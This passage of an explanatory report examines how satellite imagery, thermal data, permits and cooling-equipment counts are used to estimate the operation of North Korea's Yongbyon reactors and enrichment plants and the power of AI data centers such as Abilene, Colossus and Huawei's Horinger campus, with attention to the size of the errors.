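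The comparison is uncertain because the reported operating periods may be wrong or imprecise. Some came from other people's satellite images, and a report of an interruption "in the middle of the month" may or may not cover the day of a Landsat pass. Sunshine can also create misleading warm spots. In January 2022 the analysts saw a concentrated patch of heat in the river just south of the reactors, which they attributed to rocks and sand that low water had exposed to the sun.

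An analyst also could not convert the strength of a pattern into megawatts. The pattern was strong on December 24, 2023, and weak on January 9, 2024, though Beyond Parallel treats both reactors as operating on both dates. Their power may have fallen between those dates, but a change in the weather could also have weakened the pattern.

### From days of operation to kilograms of plutonium

Governments care less about whether a reactor is running than about how much plutonium it has made. Analysts estimate this with a short calculation:

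plutonium = thermal power × days of operation × plutonium per megawatt-day

Satellite images mostly supply the second quantity, and analysts usually have to assume the first. 38 North cites an estimate by the physicist David Albright that the light-water reactor could produce about 20 kg of plutonium a year. The estimate assumes that the reactor averages 70–80% of its full 100 MW and produces 0.85 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, with 10% then subtracted from the total. At 75% of full power, the result is about 21 kg. No satellite has measured the 70–80% figure, which is an assumption about how well the reactor will run.

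The same is true of the 5 MWe reactor, which 38 North expects to produce up to 6 kg of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb. If it also yields 0.85 grams per megawatt-day, 6 kg corresponds to an average of about 19 MW of heat. Its operating dates are fairly well established. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025), the IAEA found that the reactor began a new cycle in mid-October 2024 and was still running in November 2025. Over 400 days, it would have made 8.5 kg of plutonium at its full 25 MW and about 4.3 kg at half power. A two-week error in the start date would change the total by less than 4%.

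Counting cooling towers gives a rough check on a site's assumed power. Zhang examined a declassified US spy-satellite photograph from 1971 of two plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia. One reactor appears to have had six large towers, and it averaged 1,200 MW of heat over its lifetime. The other appears to have had eight, and it averaged 1,900 MW. Scaling the first reactor's power by the number of towers would give 1,600 MW for the second, which is 16% too low.

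The method is less accurate for a different kind of tower. China's reactor at Jiuquan had six towers in a 1972 photograph, with openings about 20 m across, compared with 30 m at Tomsk-7. Scaling by the area of the openings gives 530–630 MW. Zhang cites an outside estimate that the reactor's initial power was only 250 MW and had doubled by the early 1980s. If that is right, the estimate from the towers was closer to the reactor's later power than to its power in 1972.

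Analysts estimate the output of modern enrichment plants from floor area, because these plants give off so little heat. Their centrifuges need about a tenth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same amount of enrichment work, according to Bernstein. Zhang calculated that detecting a centrifuge plant's warm roof would take 20 m pixels and a precision of 0.1 °C. HotSat-2's pixels are much smaller, but its reported sensitivity may not be good enough.

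Lair (2026), in *Keeping up with the Kangs*, describes how floor area can be used to estimate the number of centrifuges in a plant. In September and October 2026, North Korea built an L-shaped extension, 8–10 m wide, onto its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Images taken before the roof was finished showed no interior walls, which suggested the extension would hold centrifuges rather than offices. A similar annex at Kangson, another enrichment site, holds 1,968 centrifuges in 837 square meters, or one for every 0.43 square meters. The oldest hall at Yongbyon has one for every 0.76 square meters. An estimate of the centrifuge count in a new hall of known size could therefore vary by a factor of almost 1.8, depending on which hall the analyst uses for comparison.

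Lair and two colleagues estimated that North Korea has about 19,000 centrifuges, assuming that the extension holds as many machines as the Kangson annex. With every hall full and every machine running, they could produce 354 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Because centrifuges need a tenth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does, all these plants together would draw only about 2 MW.

Indoor photographs can improve such estimates considerably. In 2025, 38 North noted six possible heat exchangers beside a large new building at Yongbyon, a sign that it might house centrifuges. In August 2026, the IAEA identified the building as an enrichment plant by matching satellite images to state media photographs of a visit by North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the photographs showed centrifuges on both floors and that the building could hold up to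 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges.

### A running reactor with a cold roof

In 2025 the 5 MWe reactor began to look cold in thermal images while it was apparently still running. Bruce Songhak Chung, a remote-sensing specialist in Seoul, described the change in Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea. In a Landsat 9 image from April 25, the reactor area was at 22–23 °C, while the surroundings averaged 19 °C. On November 3, after a summer of building work, the reactor building was at 3–4 °C, below the average for the area, but water near its outlet was at 8 °C.

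The pattern continued through the winter. In a second article for Daily NK, Chung reported that the building was at −5 to −6 °C on December 21, colder than the river beside it. On January 22, 2026, it was at −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest on the opposite bank. Chung thinks North Korea probably covered the walls and roof with thermal cladding, such as urethane foam, but leaves open whether the purpose was to hide heat from infrared satellites or to save it.

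Other sources confirm that the reactor was running, so the cold roof was a false negative. The Institute for Science and International Security saw hot water and steam in an image from December 5. The *Trilateral Statement* (2026), issued in March by the United States, Japan and the Republic of Korea, cited IAEA reporting that the reactor was still operating. Euronews (2026) reported that in April the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "rapid increase in the operations" of the reactor.

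The cladding is less certain. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) shows that workers refurbished the roof and façade between April and July, and years of rust and dirt were gone. In November, 38 North added that workers had "resealed or replaced" the roof and painted the walls. Neither account mentions insulation.

If Portsmouth's operators had added 5 cm of urethane foam to their roofs, Bernstein's equation implies that the temperature difference between roof and air on a 4 °C day would have fallen from 14 °C to less than 2 °C. The plant would still have shed nearly all its heat, because so little of it left through the roof. Data-center operators couldn't insulate their dry coolers this way, because dry coolers work by releasing heat.

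Paint could explain some of the change too, since a clean, bright roof absorbs less morning sunlight than a rusty one. In April the reactor area was only 3–4 °C warmer than its surroundings, and a change of color alone could remove that difference. Any new metal could also look colder than it is, and the building probably doesn't fill a 100 m pixel. Beyond Parallel's analysts had found weak or missing heat patterns in many months before the renovation, so a cold winter reading was not entirely new.

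A midnight image from HotSat-2 would help distinguish between these explanations. An analyst could compare it with the night image that SatVu's first satellite took on December 6, 2023, before the work began. Sunlight would not affect either image, and the reactor building would cover many pixels. If the building had gone from clearly warm to no warmer than its surroundings, insulation would become a much more likely explanation, although a change in emissivity could still explain part of the difference.

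The warm water still revealed the reactor, whatever was done to the roof. Zhang notes that an operator could, in theory, hide the warm water too by releasing it deep underwater through a long pipe with many holes. That would be difficult at Yongbyon, where the river runs low enough in winter to expose parts of its bed.

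## Counting cooling equipment at AI data centers

Zhang's rough check on the Soviet reactors at Tomsk-7 scaled their power by the number of cooling towers. Epoch AI applies the same idea to AI data centers, but its images are much sharper and it uses the specifications of many cooling products instead of a single reference site. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the group, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it starts with cooling because direct information about a site's power is often scarce, and that analysts can then relate the power estimate to computing capacity and construction cost.

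### From fans to megawatts

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment in the image, then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch AI has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit regressions, formulas that predict a unit's cooling capacity from these features. It uses one regression for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers.

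Two formulas then convert cooling capacity to electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is more than 1 because the cooling equipment has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the servers. It is less than the peak PUE because some of the facility's electricity, such as the power for outdoor fans, never heats the inside of the building.

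Barth, Menberg and colleagues published the coefficients of a similar set of regressions in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, which allows a worked example. From data on 527 models of air-cooled condenser, the part of an air-cooled chiller that holds the fans, they found that each fan corresponds to about 53.3 kW of cooling. This fits the heat balance, since more fans move more air.

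A chiller with 24 fans, like those at Abilene, would have a cooling capacity of about 1.28 MW, so a building with 100 of them would have 128 MW. Dividing by an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 116 MW, and multiplying that by an assumed peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 163 MW.

### Seven towers in Omaha

Epoch AI's most detailed public example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

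A permit document provides a check. It gives the nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit gives a water flow rate, and the convention assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 K) as it passes through the tower. If Google's engineers had designed the towers to cool it by 7 °F, the same flow would carry away only 148 MW of heat.

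The size of a "ton" also depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Barth and colleagues use the same 3 gallons a minute but count a ton as 3.51 kW, which would give 169 MW for Omaha. Their ton is the heat a chiller removes from the building. The larger ton adds the heat from the chiller's compressor, which the tower also has to shed. An analyst who wants the IT power needs to know whether the towers serve chillers, which are usually indoors.

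The gap between the towers' capacity and the computing power they serve is larger. Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each completed building. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the first formula would give 191 MW, about 2.4 times as much. The entry cites details of the towers from a draft air permit but doesn't explain the difference. Spare towers could explain part of it, as could a design that cools the water by less than the convention assumes. The close match with the permit therefore supports the estimate of the towers' nominal capacity, but not the method's estimate of IT power.

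### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives three error figures for its model, each based on a different comparison. The last column of this table converts each figure into a range for the true value when the model's estimate is 100 MW.

| Published figure | What it compares | Range for an estimate of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 2 | Predicted cooling capacity and product specifications at different operating points | 50–200 MW |
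| 77–118% | The model's predictions and reference values for particular sites, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips | 85–130 MW |
| Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | Estimated and actual IT power | 71–140 MW |

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of 2 because a cooling unit's capacity depends on conditions such as fan speed, water temperature and outside temperature. Temperature can have as large an effect as fan speed. With its fans at the same speed, a dry cooler that receives liquid at 45 °C can shed roughly twice as much heat when the outside air is at 25 °C as when it is at 35 °C. An earlier version of Epoch AI's method, which 404 Media quoted, attributed the spread to "the chosen fan speed". Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors as large as a factor of 2 in practice.

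The range of 77–118% overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI says the largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites that were used to tune it. The reference values are also estimates or stated capacities, and none of those Epoch AI describes is an electricity meter reading. Epoch AI's estimates were near-perfect in two cases where it obtained what it calls a ground-truth cooling capacity, but one of these appears to be Omaha, where the ground truth is a nominal figure in a permit.

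The factor of 1.4 is the most useful of the three for anyone relying on a single estimate. One estimate in five is still off by more than that, which would affect how often a check on a power cap raised a false alarm.

Barth and colleagues tested the same idea more independently by comparing their regressions' estimates with installed equipment that they had not used to fit the regressions. The equipment was 36 air-cooled chillers on a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany, with a known total capacity of 14.9 MW. The estimate of the total was 7.7% too high, and the errors for individual chillers averaged 18.5% of the average chiller capacity. For chillers larger than 400 kW, no error exceeded 25%.

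Their estimates for cooling towers were much worse. New York State's register of towers gave the capacities of 596 towers in Manhattan, which total 2.3 GW. The estimated total was 23% too high, and errors for individual towers averaged 48%. The regression generally overestimated towers above 16 MW, and the Omaha towers are about 30 MW each. Epoch AI's model may do better because it also uses fan size, whereas this regression used only the tower's footprint. Even so, this is a good reason to trust a count of chillers more than a count of towers.

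After correcting their regressions with these results, Barth and colleagues put the uncertainty at 51% for a typical building in Manhattan but only about 2% for the whole island. The errors largely cancel across the island because it has thousands of different units. They would cancel much less at a data center with 100 identical chillers, because any error in the capacity of one would be repeated for the rest.

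### Misread and hidden equipment

The largest error Epoch AI describes is its estimate of 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook dry condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original figure. It bases this figure on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data, and doesn't mention the cooling model.

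The physics would lead us to expect an error of about this size. A 5.5 m fan that moves 250 kg of air a second through dry equipment, warming the air by 15 K, would remove about 3.8 MW of heat. Epoch AI's model assigns about 15 MW to a fan of the same size on a wet tower, because the air also carries off water vapor. From above, both dry equipment and wet towers appear as rectangular blocks with large round openings.

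In this case an outsider could have checked the cooling type without an image. In a leaflet about its Wisconsin sites, Microsoft (2025) said the sites would use "mostly zero-water cooling solutions". An analyst studying a site in a more secretive country might have no such document.

Comparing the result with the building's size exposed the 1.5 GW error, but smaller errors are harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings at the same site and described each as using around a gigawatt, though it warned that these estimates were more speculative than Epoch AI's others. The current figure for the first building corresponds to about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, less than half of what Epoch AI published in November 2025.

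Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count. The gap is important for now because Amazon owns the largest site in the database, at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as AI equipment packs more power into the same space.

Floor area is a poor substitute. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled data on 403 large US sites and found an average of about 1.6 kW of facility capacity per square meter of building. But their state averages imply about 1.3 kW in Iowa and 6.7 kW in Wyoming, where they counted only two sites. At those densities, a building of 50,000 square meters could have a capacity of 65 to 335 MW. Guidi and colleagues note that newer AI sites can be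 much denser than older cloud sites, so the average would tend to underestimate capacity at the buildings that matter most to an agreement on AI.

Permits are often more helpful. US data centers normally need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications list the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, where the generators may cover much less.

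### Checking one estimate against another

Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence because each can be wrong. It has six sources for the power of the Stargate site in Abilene, including direct reports of capacity, the cooling model and a model based on chips. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The range for one building, 139 to 190 MW, is fairly narrow, but the site has eight buildings of the same design, so the range for the whole site is 1,112 to 1,520 MW. The difference of about 400 MW is more than the capacity of most data centers in the database.

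Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building 103 MW of IT power. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This supports the figure but doesn't test the cooling model, because Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported 103 MW per building.

The chip model uses another formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

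The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this chip-based model more than the cooling model, but chips aren't visible in satellite images, so the chip count usually has to come from the company.

The two models' estimates for xAI's Colossus 2 site can be compared with a company filing. In August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers and estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling in *xAI's Colossus 2*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. A SpaceX filing later described the site's first group of computers as about 110,000 chips using about 210 MW.

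Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets the 210 MW as the power of the AI servers alone. Multiplying by 1.14 to include overhead gives 239 MW of IT power, so the cooling estimate was 16% too low. By June 2026 the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers, or 946 MW with overhead, so the cooling estimate was about 10% too low. Both errors are well within a factor of 1.4. The first comparison was not a blind test, though, because Epoch AI's early estimate of 110,000 chips also drew on posts by Elon Musk, whose company runs the data center.

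Cooling counts are most persuasive when they contradict a large claim. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice that, it would be only 700 MW. *From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, estimated the same month that the site was close to reaching 400 MW of IT capacity.

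Bontigui and Patel identified about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units, which spray mist into the incoming air on hot days. Epoch AI lists the site's equipment as air-cooled condensers and air-cooled chillers. The two groups reached similar totals but did not fully agree on what they were counting. Their agreement on megawatts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both may rely on the same manufacturers' specifications.

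SemiAnalysis has published less about its method than Epoch AI has, and its public description contains no formulas or error figures. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* is a spreadsheet for paying clients that covers more than 5,000 sites. The firm combines property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images, and uses computer vision to speed up measurements. It estimates a site's design capacity partly from the size of its cooling plant and generator yards.

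SemiAnalysis has reported that its forecast of the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. The forecast is stable but could still be wrong, because a method that overestimated every chiller by 20% would give equally steady results.

The Federation of American Scientists explains how to recognize the equipment in an image and leaves the calculation of power to Epoch AI. Its analyst contributed to Epoch AI's database, so it isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's work. It reports that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's first Colossus site ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power, and Anthropic, which rents the site, said in May 2026 that it had more than 300 MW.

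The Federation's analyst also used the substations at that site. The Memphis utility had published an image labeling one of them as 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plan to provide another 150 MW. The comparison worked only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

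### How many sites the database covers

At its launch in November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that coverage had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. The group takes the worldwide total from its separate estimate of chip sales.

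The width of the interval matters more than the errors at individual sites, and measuring every known site perfectly would not narrow it. If the database covers 79% of computing capacity, the missing capacity is about a quarter of what it includes. If it covers 30%, the missing capacity is more than twice what it includes.

The analysts find most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then use images to locate and study them. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, saw a large patch of cleared land and recognized buildings like those they had identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio. A data center would be harder to find this way if its owner avoided publicity and used an unfamiliar design.

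The database probably misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could account for a large amount of computing. It also excludes most data centers that began operating before 2024. Its coverage outside the United States is growing, and its fifth-largest site is now in Malaysia. Epoch AI has studied Huawei's Horinger site in China in a separate report. But permits are harder to obtain in many countries, so estimates there rely more on images.

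Software could help search larger areas. Barth, Schüppler, Menberg and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks*, trained a model to find chillers and cooling towers. In an industrial district of Freiburg, Germany, it found units with 88% of the estimated 205 MW of cooling capacity, and 88% of its detections were correct. In the city center it found 87% of the capacity, but almost a quarter of its detections were false. Searching a whole country would produce many more false detections, which people would have to check. The software would also detect large cooling systems at other sites, such as factories and hospitals.

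### Why a count measures capacity

A chiller looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is running hard or switched off. The Federation points out that analysts can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast the fans are turning, so it treats the results as approximate capacity, not operational energy use. Epoch AI writes in one passage that newly installed cooling equipment indicates how much IT power a site is using today, though with wide error bars. Its own history of the Abilene site shows why this claim is too strong.

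On March 24, 2026, the third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete from above. Counting the cooling equipment at all four buildings would have given an estimate of about 412 MW of IT power. But on April 22 Oracle announced that 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of only the first two buildings. For at least a month, the equipment could have supported about twice the computing that was running. Epoch AI avoided this overestimate because it had Oracle's statement and had noticed that few cars were parked beside the new buildings.

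Spare equipment adds to the overestimate. Barth and colleagues note that many data centers follow an "N + 1" rule, installing one more chiller than a system needs. If a hall needs four chillers and has five, counting them all overestimates the required capacity by 25%, but if 100 chillers share one spare, the error is only 1%. An analyst can't tell from the image which arrangement a site uses or which units are spares.

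Counting cooling equipment can also underestimate a site's power. Manufacturers rate the equipment for particular conditions, often hot ones, and the same unit can shed more heat when the air is cool. A site could therefore run more servers in winter than its rated cooling capacity suggests, if its electrical supply allowed it. The count gives an approximate upper limit on the site's power, and that limit changes with the weather.

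Even the capacity can change quickly. In September 2025, xAI was removing some air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then raised it back to 340 MW in November. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all of the chillers. An analyst with images from only July and February would have missed the temporary drop in capacity.

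Analysts usually estimate actual electricity use by multiplying capacity by a typical load. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database have a total facility capacity of 19.6 GW and says that average use is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be 11.8–15.7 GW. Bontigui and Patel assume 70% for Colossus 2. With 400 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.15, this gives an average of 322 MW, or 2.8 terawatt-hours a year. Guidi and colleagues use four values from 48% to 70% for their 403 sites, so their estimates of annual electricity use range from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours.

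These percentages come from assumptions or other data, not from the images. They are averages over many sites or long periods and, like the national averages for power stations, can be far from the true value at any one site.

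## Signs that a data center is running: thermal images, moving fans and vapor

Details in an image can sometimes show whether cooling units are switched on, which a count of the units can't. At working data centers, analysts have found warm equipment in thermal images, and turning fans and vapor in ordinary photographs. But no one in the published cases compared what the image showed with the site's electricity meter.

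### A bitcoin mine in Texas

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers earn digital currency by competing to solve numerical puzzles. The image's pixels are 3.5 m wide, so viewers can distinguish individual roofs, cooling units and transformer yards, some of which are much warmer than others.

SatVu didn't name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale and puts its electricity use at 700 MW. That figure describes the size of the site. The actual draw when the image was taken could have been far lower, because Bitcoin miners in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive. The image was about two years old when SatVu published it. According to *SatVu Plans to Target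 Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, an article on the space-industry news site Payload, it came from HotSat-1, which stopped working in December 2023.

The image shows that parts of the site were warmer than others. SatVu says it also shows which parts were active and which were dormant, and which substations and cooling systems were under load. This is plausible for the cooling systems but less certain for the substations, because connected transformers stay warm even without a load. A building that looks cool might be idle, or it might have a bare metal roof. Only the mine's own records could settle such cases, and SatVu published no comparison with them.

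SatVu makes broader claims to investors. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that the company's images can reveal when a new data center starts up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. That would take at least one image from before the start and one from after, but the Rockdale release contains only one image. SatVu also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, which can't be true because clouds block an infrared camera's view. It suggests that a campus that looks hotter than its peers is less efficient, but the campus might instead be busier, or its fans might be turning more slowly.

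The claim about start-up dates is still the most believable of these. A bank of coolers that was at air temperature in March and is 10 K warmer in April has almost certainly been switched on, and an analyst can tell this without knowing the exact airflow or emissivity. Analysts could test the claim with HotSat-2 images of sites whose opening dates later become public. The first images SatVu released from that satellite, in May 2026, showed two oil refineries and a gas plant.

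### Landsat images and the "data heat island"

Landsat's thermal images, which have 100 m pixels, are free, and researchers have begun using them to study data centers. A poster by Friedland and Holloway, on the website of HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, includes a Landsat 8 thermal image from the first half of 2022 in which the QTS Atlanta 1 data center is visibly warmer than its surroundings. Friedland and Holloway present the image as useful for understanding the facility's excess heat and leave changes over time to future work.

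A large roof can look warm in a mid-morning image even if the building is empty. *HeatMat* (2026) describes a simulation of how a city's surface materials affect its temperature. For Detroit on July 27, 2024, the simulated pattern of hot and cool areas was very similar to the one Landsat recorded. To attribute the warmth in Atlanta to servers, an analyst would need an image of the site from before the building opened, or one of a nearby warehouse with a similar roof.

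The most widely reported study of heat around data centers uses much coarser images. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, took surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a grid of 500 m cells. They started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal changes and outliers, they had 6,733 data points. For each site, they calculated:

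temperature change = average temperature in a given month − average over the preceding months

Marinoni and colleagues found that in the month when a data center began operating, the land was on average 2.07 °C warmer than over the previous five years, with changes ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from the sites, with some effect out to 10 km, and calculated that up to 343 million people could be affected. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported these figures. According to the Uptime Institute, opponents of data centers in the United States have since added the heat island to the harms they want operators to address.

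The waste heat is far too small to produce this warming. The Uptime Institute says that the sites in the study typically use 10–20 MW. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers about 64 square kilometers. If each square meter of ground loses 20 watts per kelvin of warming, as in the earlier example of a roof in light wind, keeping the whole circle 1 K warmer would take about 1,300 MW. A 20 MW data center could supply less than 2% of that, even if all its heat went into the ground instead of the air. The blogger Andy Masley similarly estimated that exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of the warming.

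The mismatch is even larger for whole regions. Marinoni and colleagues suggest that their approach could help explain an unusual rise of about 2 °C in Aragón, a Spanish region with many data centers. At the same rate of heat loss, warming all of Aragón's 47,700 square kilometers by 2 °C would take about 1,900 GW, roughly half of the world's average electricity generation.

Masley and the Uptime Institute offer the simpler explanation that the buildings themselves are hot. A 500 m cell covers 250,000 square meters. If new roofs and parking lots cover 100,000 square meters of it and average 5 K warmer than the fields they replaced, the cell warms by 2 K even with no servers running. Marinoni and colleagues excluded dense urban areas to limit the influence of other human activity, but they describe neither a correction for the new construction itself nor a control group, such as warehouses built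 in the same years.

New construction doesn't fully explain the temperature jump either. Roofs and paving go up over a year or more, so most of their effect should already be present in the months just before opening. The jump should therefore be much smaller when measured against the previous 12 months than against the previous ten years, but Marinoni and colleagues found 2.03 °C and 2.12 °C, respectively. No site became cooler, which is also odd because ordinary weather should have made the opening month unusually cool at many of them. These patterns suggest that the way the data were selected or processed contributed to the result.

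*Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that a satellite measures radiation from the surfaces in its view, while heat stress depends on air temperature, humidity, wind and sunlight. The warming, whatever its cause, therefore doesn't show how hot the air became for people living nearby.

Researchers at Arizona State University avoided several of these problems by measuring air temperature directly in Phoenix. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centers, AZ Big Media reported. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW. Some cars measured upwind while others measured downwind, so the upwind readings served as a control. Gizmodo reported that air leaving rooftop condensers can be 8–14 °C warmer than its surroundings, and the team found warming of up to about 2 °C downwind.

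The exhaust temperature differences are close to the 10 K in the earlier heat-balance example. If the range of 8–14 °C covers all four sites, these differences varied by a factor of less than two, while facility size varied by a factor of almost five. Most of the variation in heat would then have come from how much air the fans moved.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

The most detailed public attempt to tell which buildings at an AI data center are running is an investigation of a Huawei campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, based mainly on ordinary satellite photographs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes the investigation for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a dated history of each building.

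Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, called West, South and North. The three-story buildings look nearly identical, but those in the North Zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye conclude that the North Zone probably doesn't contain powerful AI chips. They counted only the West and South zones.

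By February 2025, Building 1 in the West Zone was structurally complete. These are the main observations since then, with the total IT power that Epoch AI considered operational at each date:

| Image | Building | Signs | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | 1 (West) | Colored motion artifacts on some fans | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | 1 (West) | Vapor over some cooling towers | 42 MW |
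| March 5, 2026 | 4 (South) | Cooling towers added, but no vapor and a crane overhead | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | 4 (South) | Colored motion artifacts on some fans; parked cars | 87 MW |
| June 7, 2026 | 2 (West) | Structurally complete, with construction equipment around it | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | 5 (South) | Colored motion artifacts on some fans | 170 MW |

The colored artifacts, which Cottier and Bye call "ghosts", appear because many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, and software then overlays the three images. The colors line up on a roof, but a moving object is in a different place in each image and leaves colored fringes. A cooling-tower fan that turns three times a second makes almost a third of a turn in a tenth of a second, so its blades no longer match from one color to the next.

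This is good evidence that a fan was moving, and it doesn't require a thermal camera. It also goes beyond what the Federation of American Scientists expected of ordinary photographs, which its analyst considers better for tracking construction than operation. The analyst also notes that parked vehicles, which Epoch AI counted as a supporting sign at Building 4, show little more than that staff are probably on site.

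The ghosts are much less informative about the fan's speed, and so about the heat load. A fan with eight identical blades looks the same after every eighth of a turn, so many different speeds could produce the same ghosts. A turning fan also doesn't prove that the building is full of working servers. Engineers run the cooling system to test it before the servers arrive, sometimes using electric heaters in place of the servers, and wind can turn a fan that is switched off.

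Vapor is stronger evidence than a moving fan in one respect, because a visible plume normally means that a tower is releasing warm, moist air, while a fan can turn over a dry, cold tower. Plumes are easiest to see in cold air, which may be why vapor appeared in the March image while Epoch AI relied on fans in May, June and August. A lack of vapor is therefore better evidence that a tower is idle in winter than in summer. Even in March, Epoch AI used the crane as well as vapor to judge that Building 4 wasn't yet operating at full capacity.

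These signs show only whether a building is running, but Epoch AI adds the building's full capacity to its total each time. It added 83 MW for Building 5 on the date of an image that showed only some of the building's fans turning. The building might have been drawing all 83 MW that day, or just 10 MW while technicians installed the rest of the servers. For Building 2, Epoch AI allows three months after completion for the servers to be installed and the building to reach full operation. It projects that the building will start on December 22, 2026, based on a local government notice that the owner had filed completion papers around September 23.

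The dates are approximate too, because Epoch AI's page lists only seven high-resolution images of the campus. Building 5 still needed some work on May 12 and was apparently running on August 18, so it could have started at any time in the 98 days between. For Building 4, the gap between the March and May images is 68 days.

### From running buildings to megawatts at Horinger

The figures of 42, 87 and 170 MW come from more than the images. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's cooling-equipment model to estimate that the four completed buildings, including Building 2, have a combined IT capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI's history gives the same four buildings only 216 MW once Building 2 starts. The difference is a reported rack-occupancy rate of about 76%, by which Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each building:

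286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW

Rack occupancy is the share of server racks in use. The reported rate covers the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. Before adjusting for occupancy, the three running buildings would have a capacity of about 224 MW. At 50% occupancy, the estimate would be 112 MW instead of 170 MW, but photographs of the roof would look the same.

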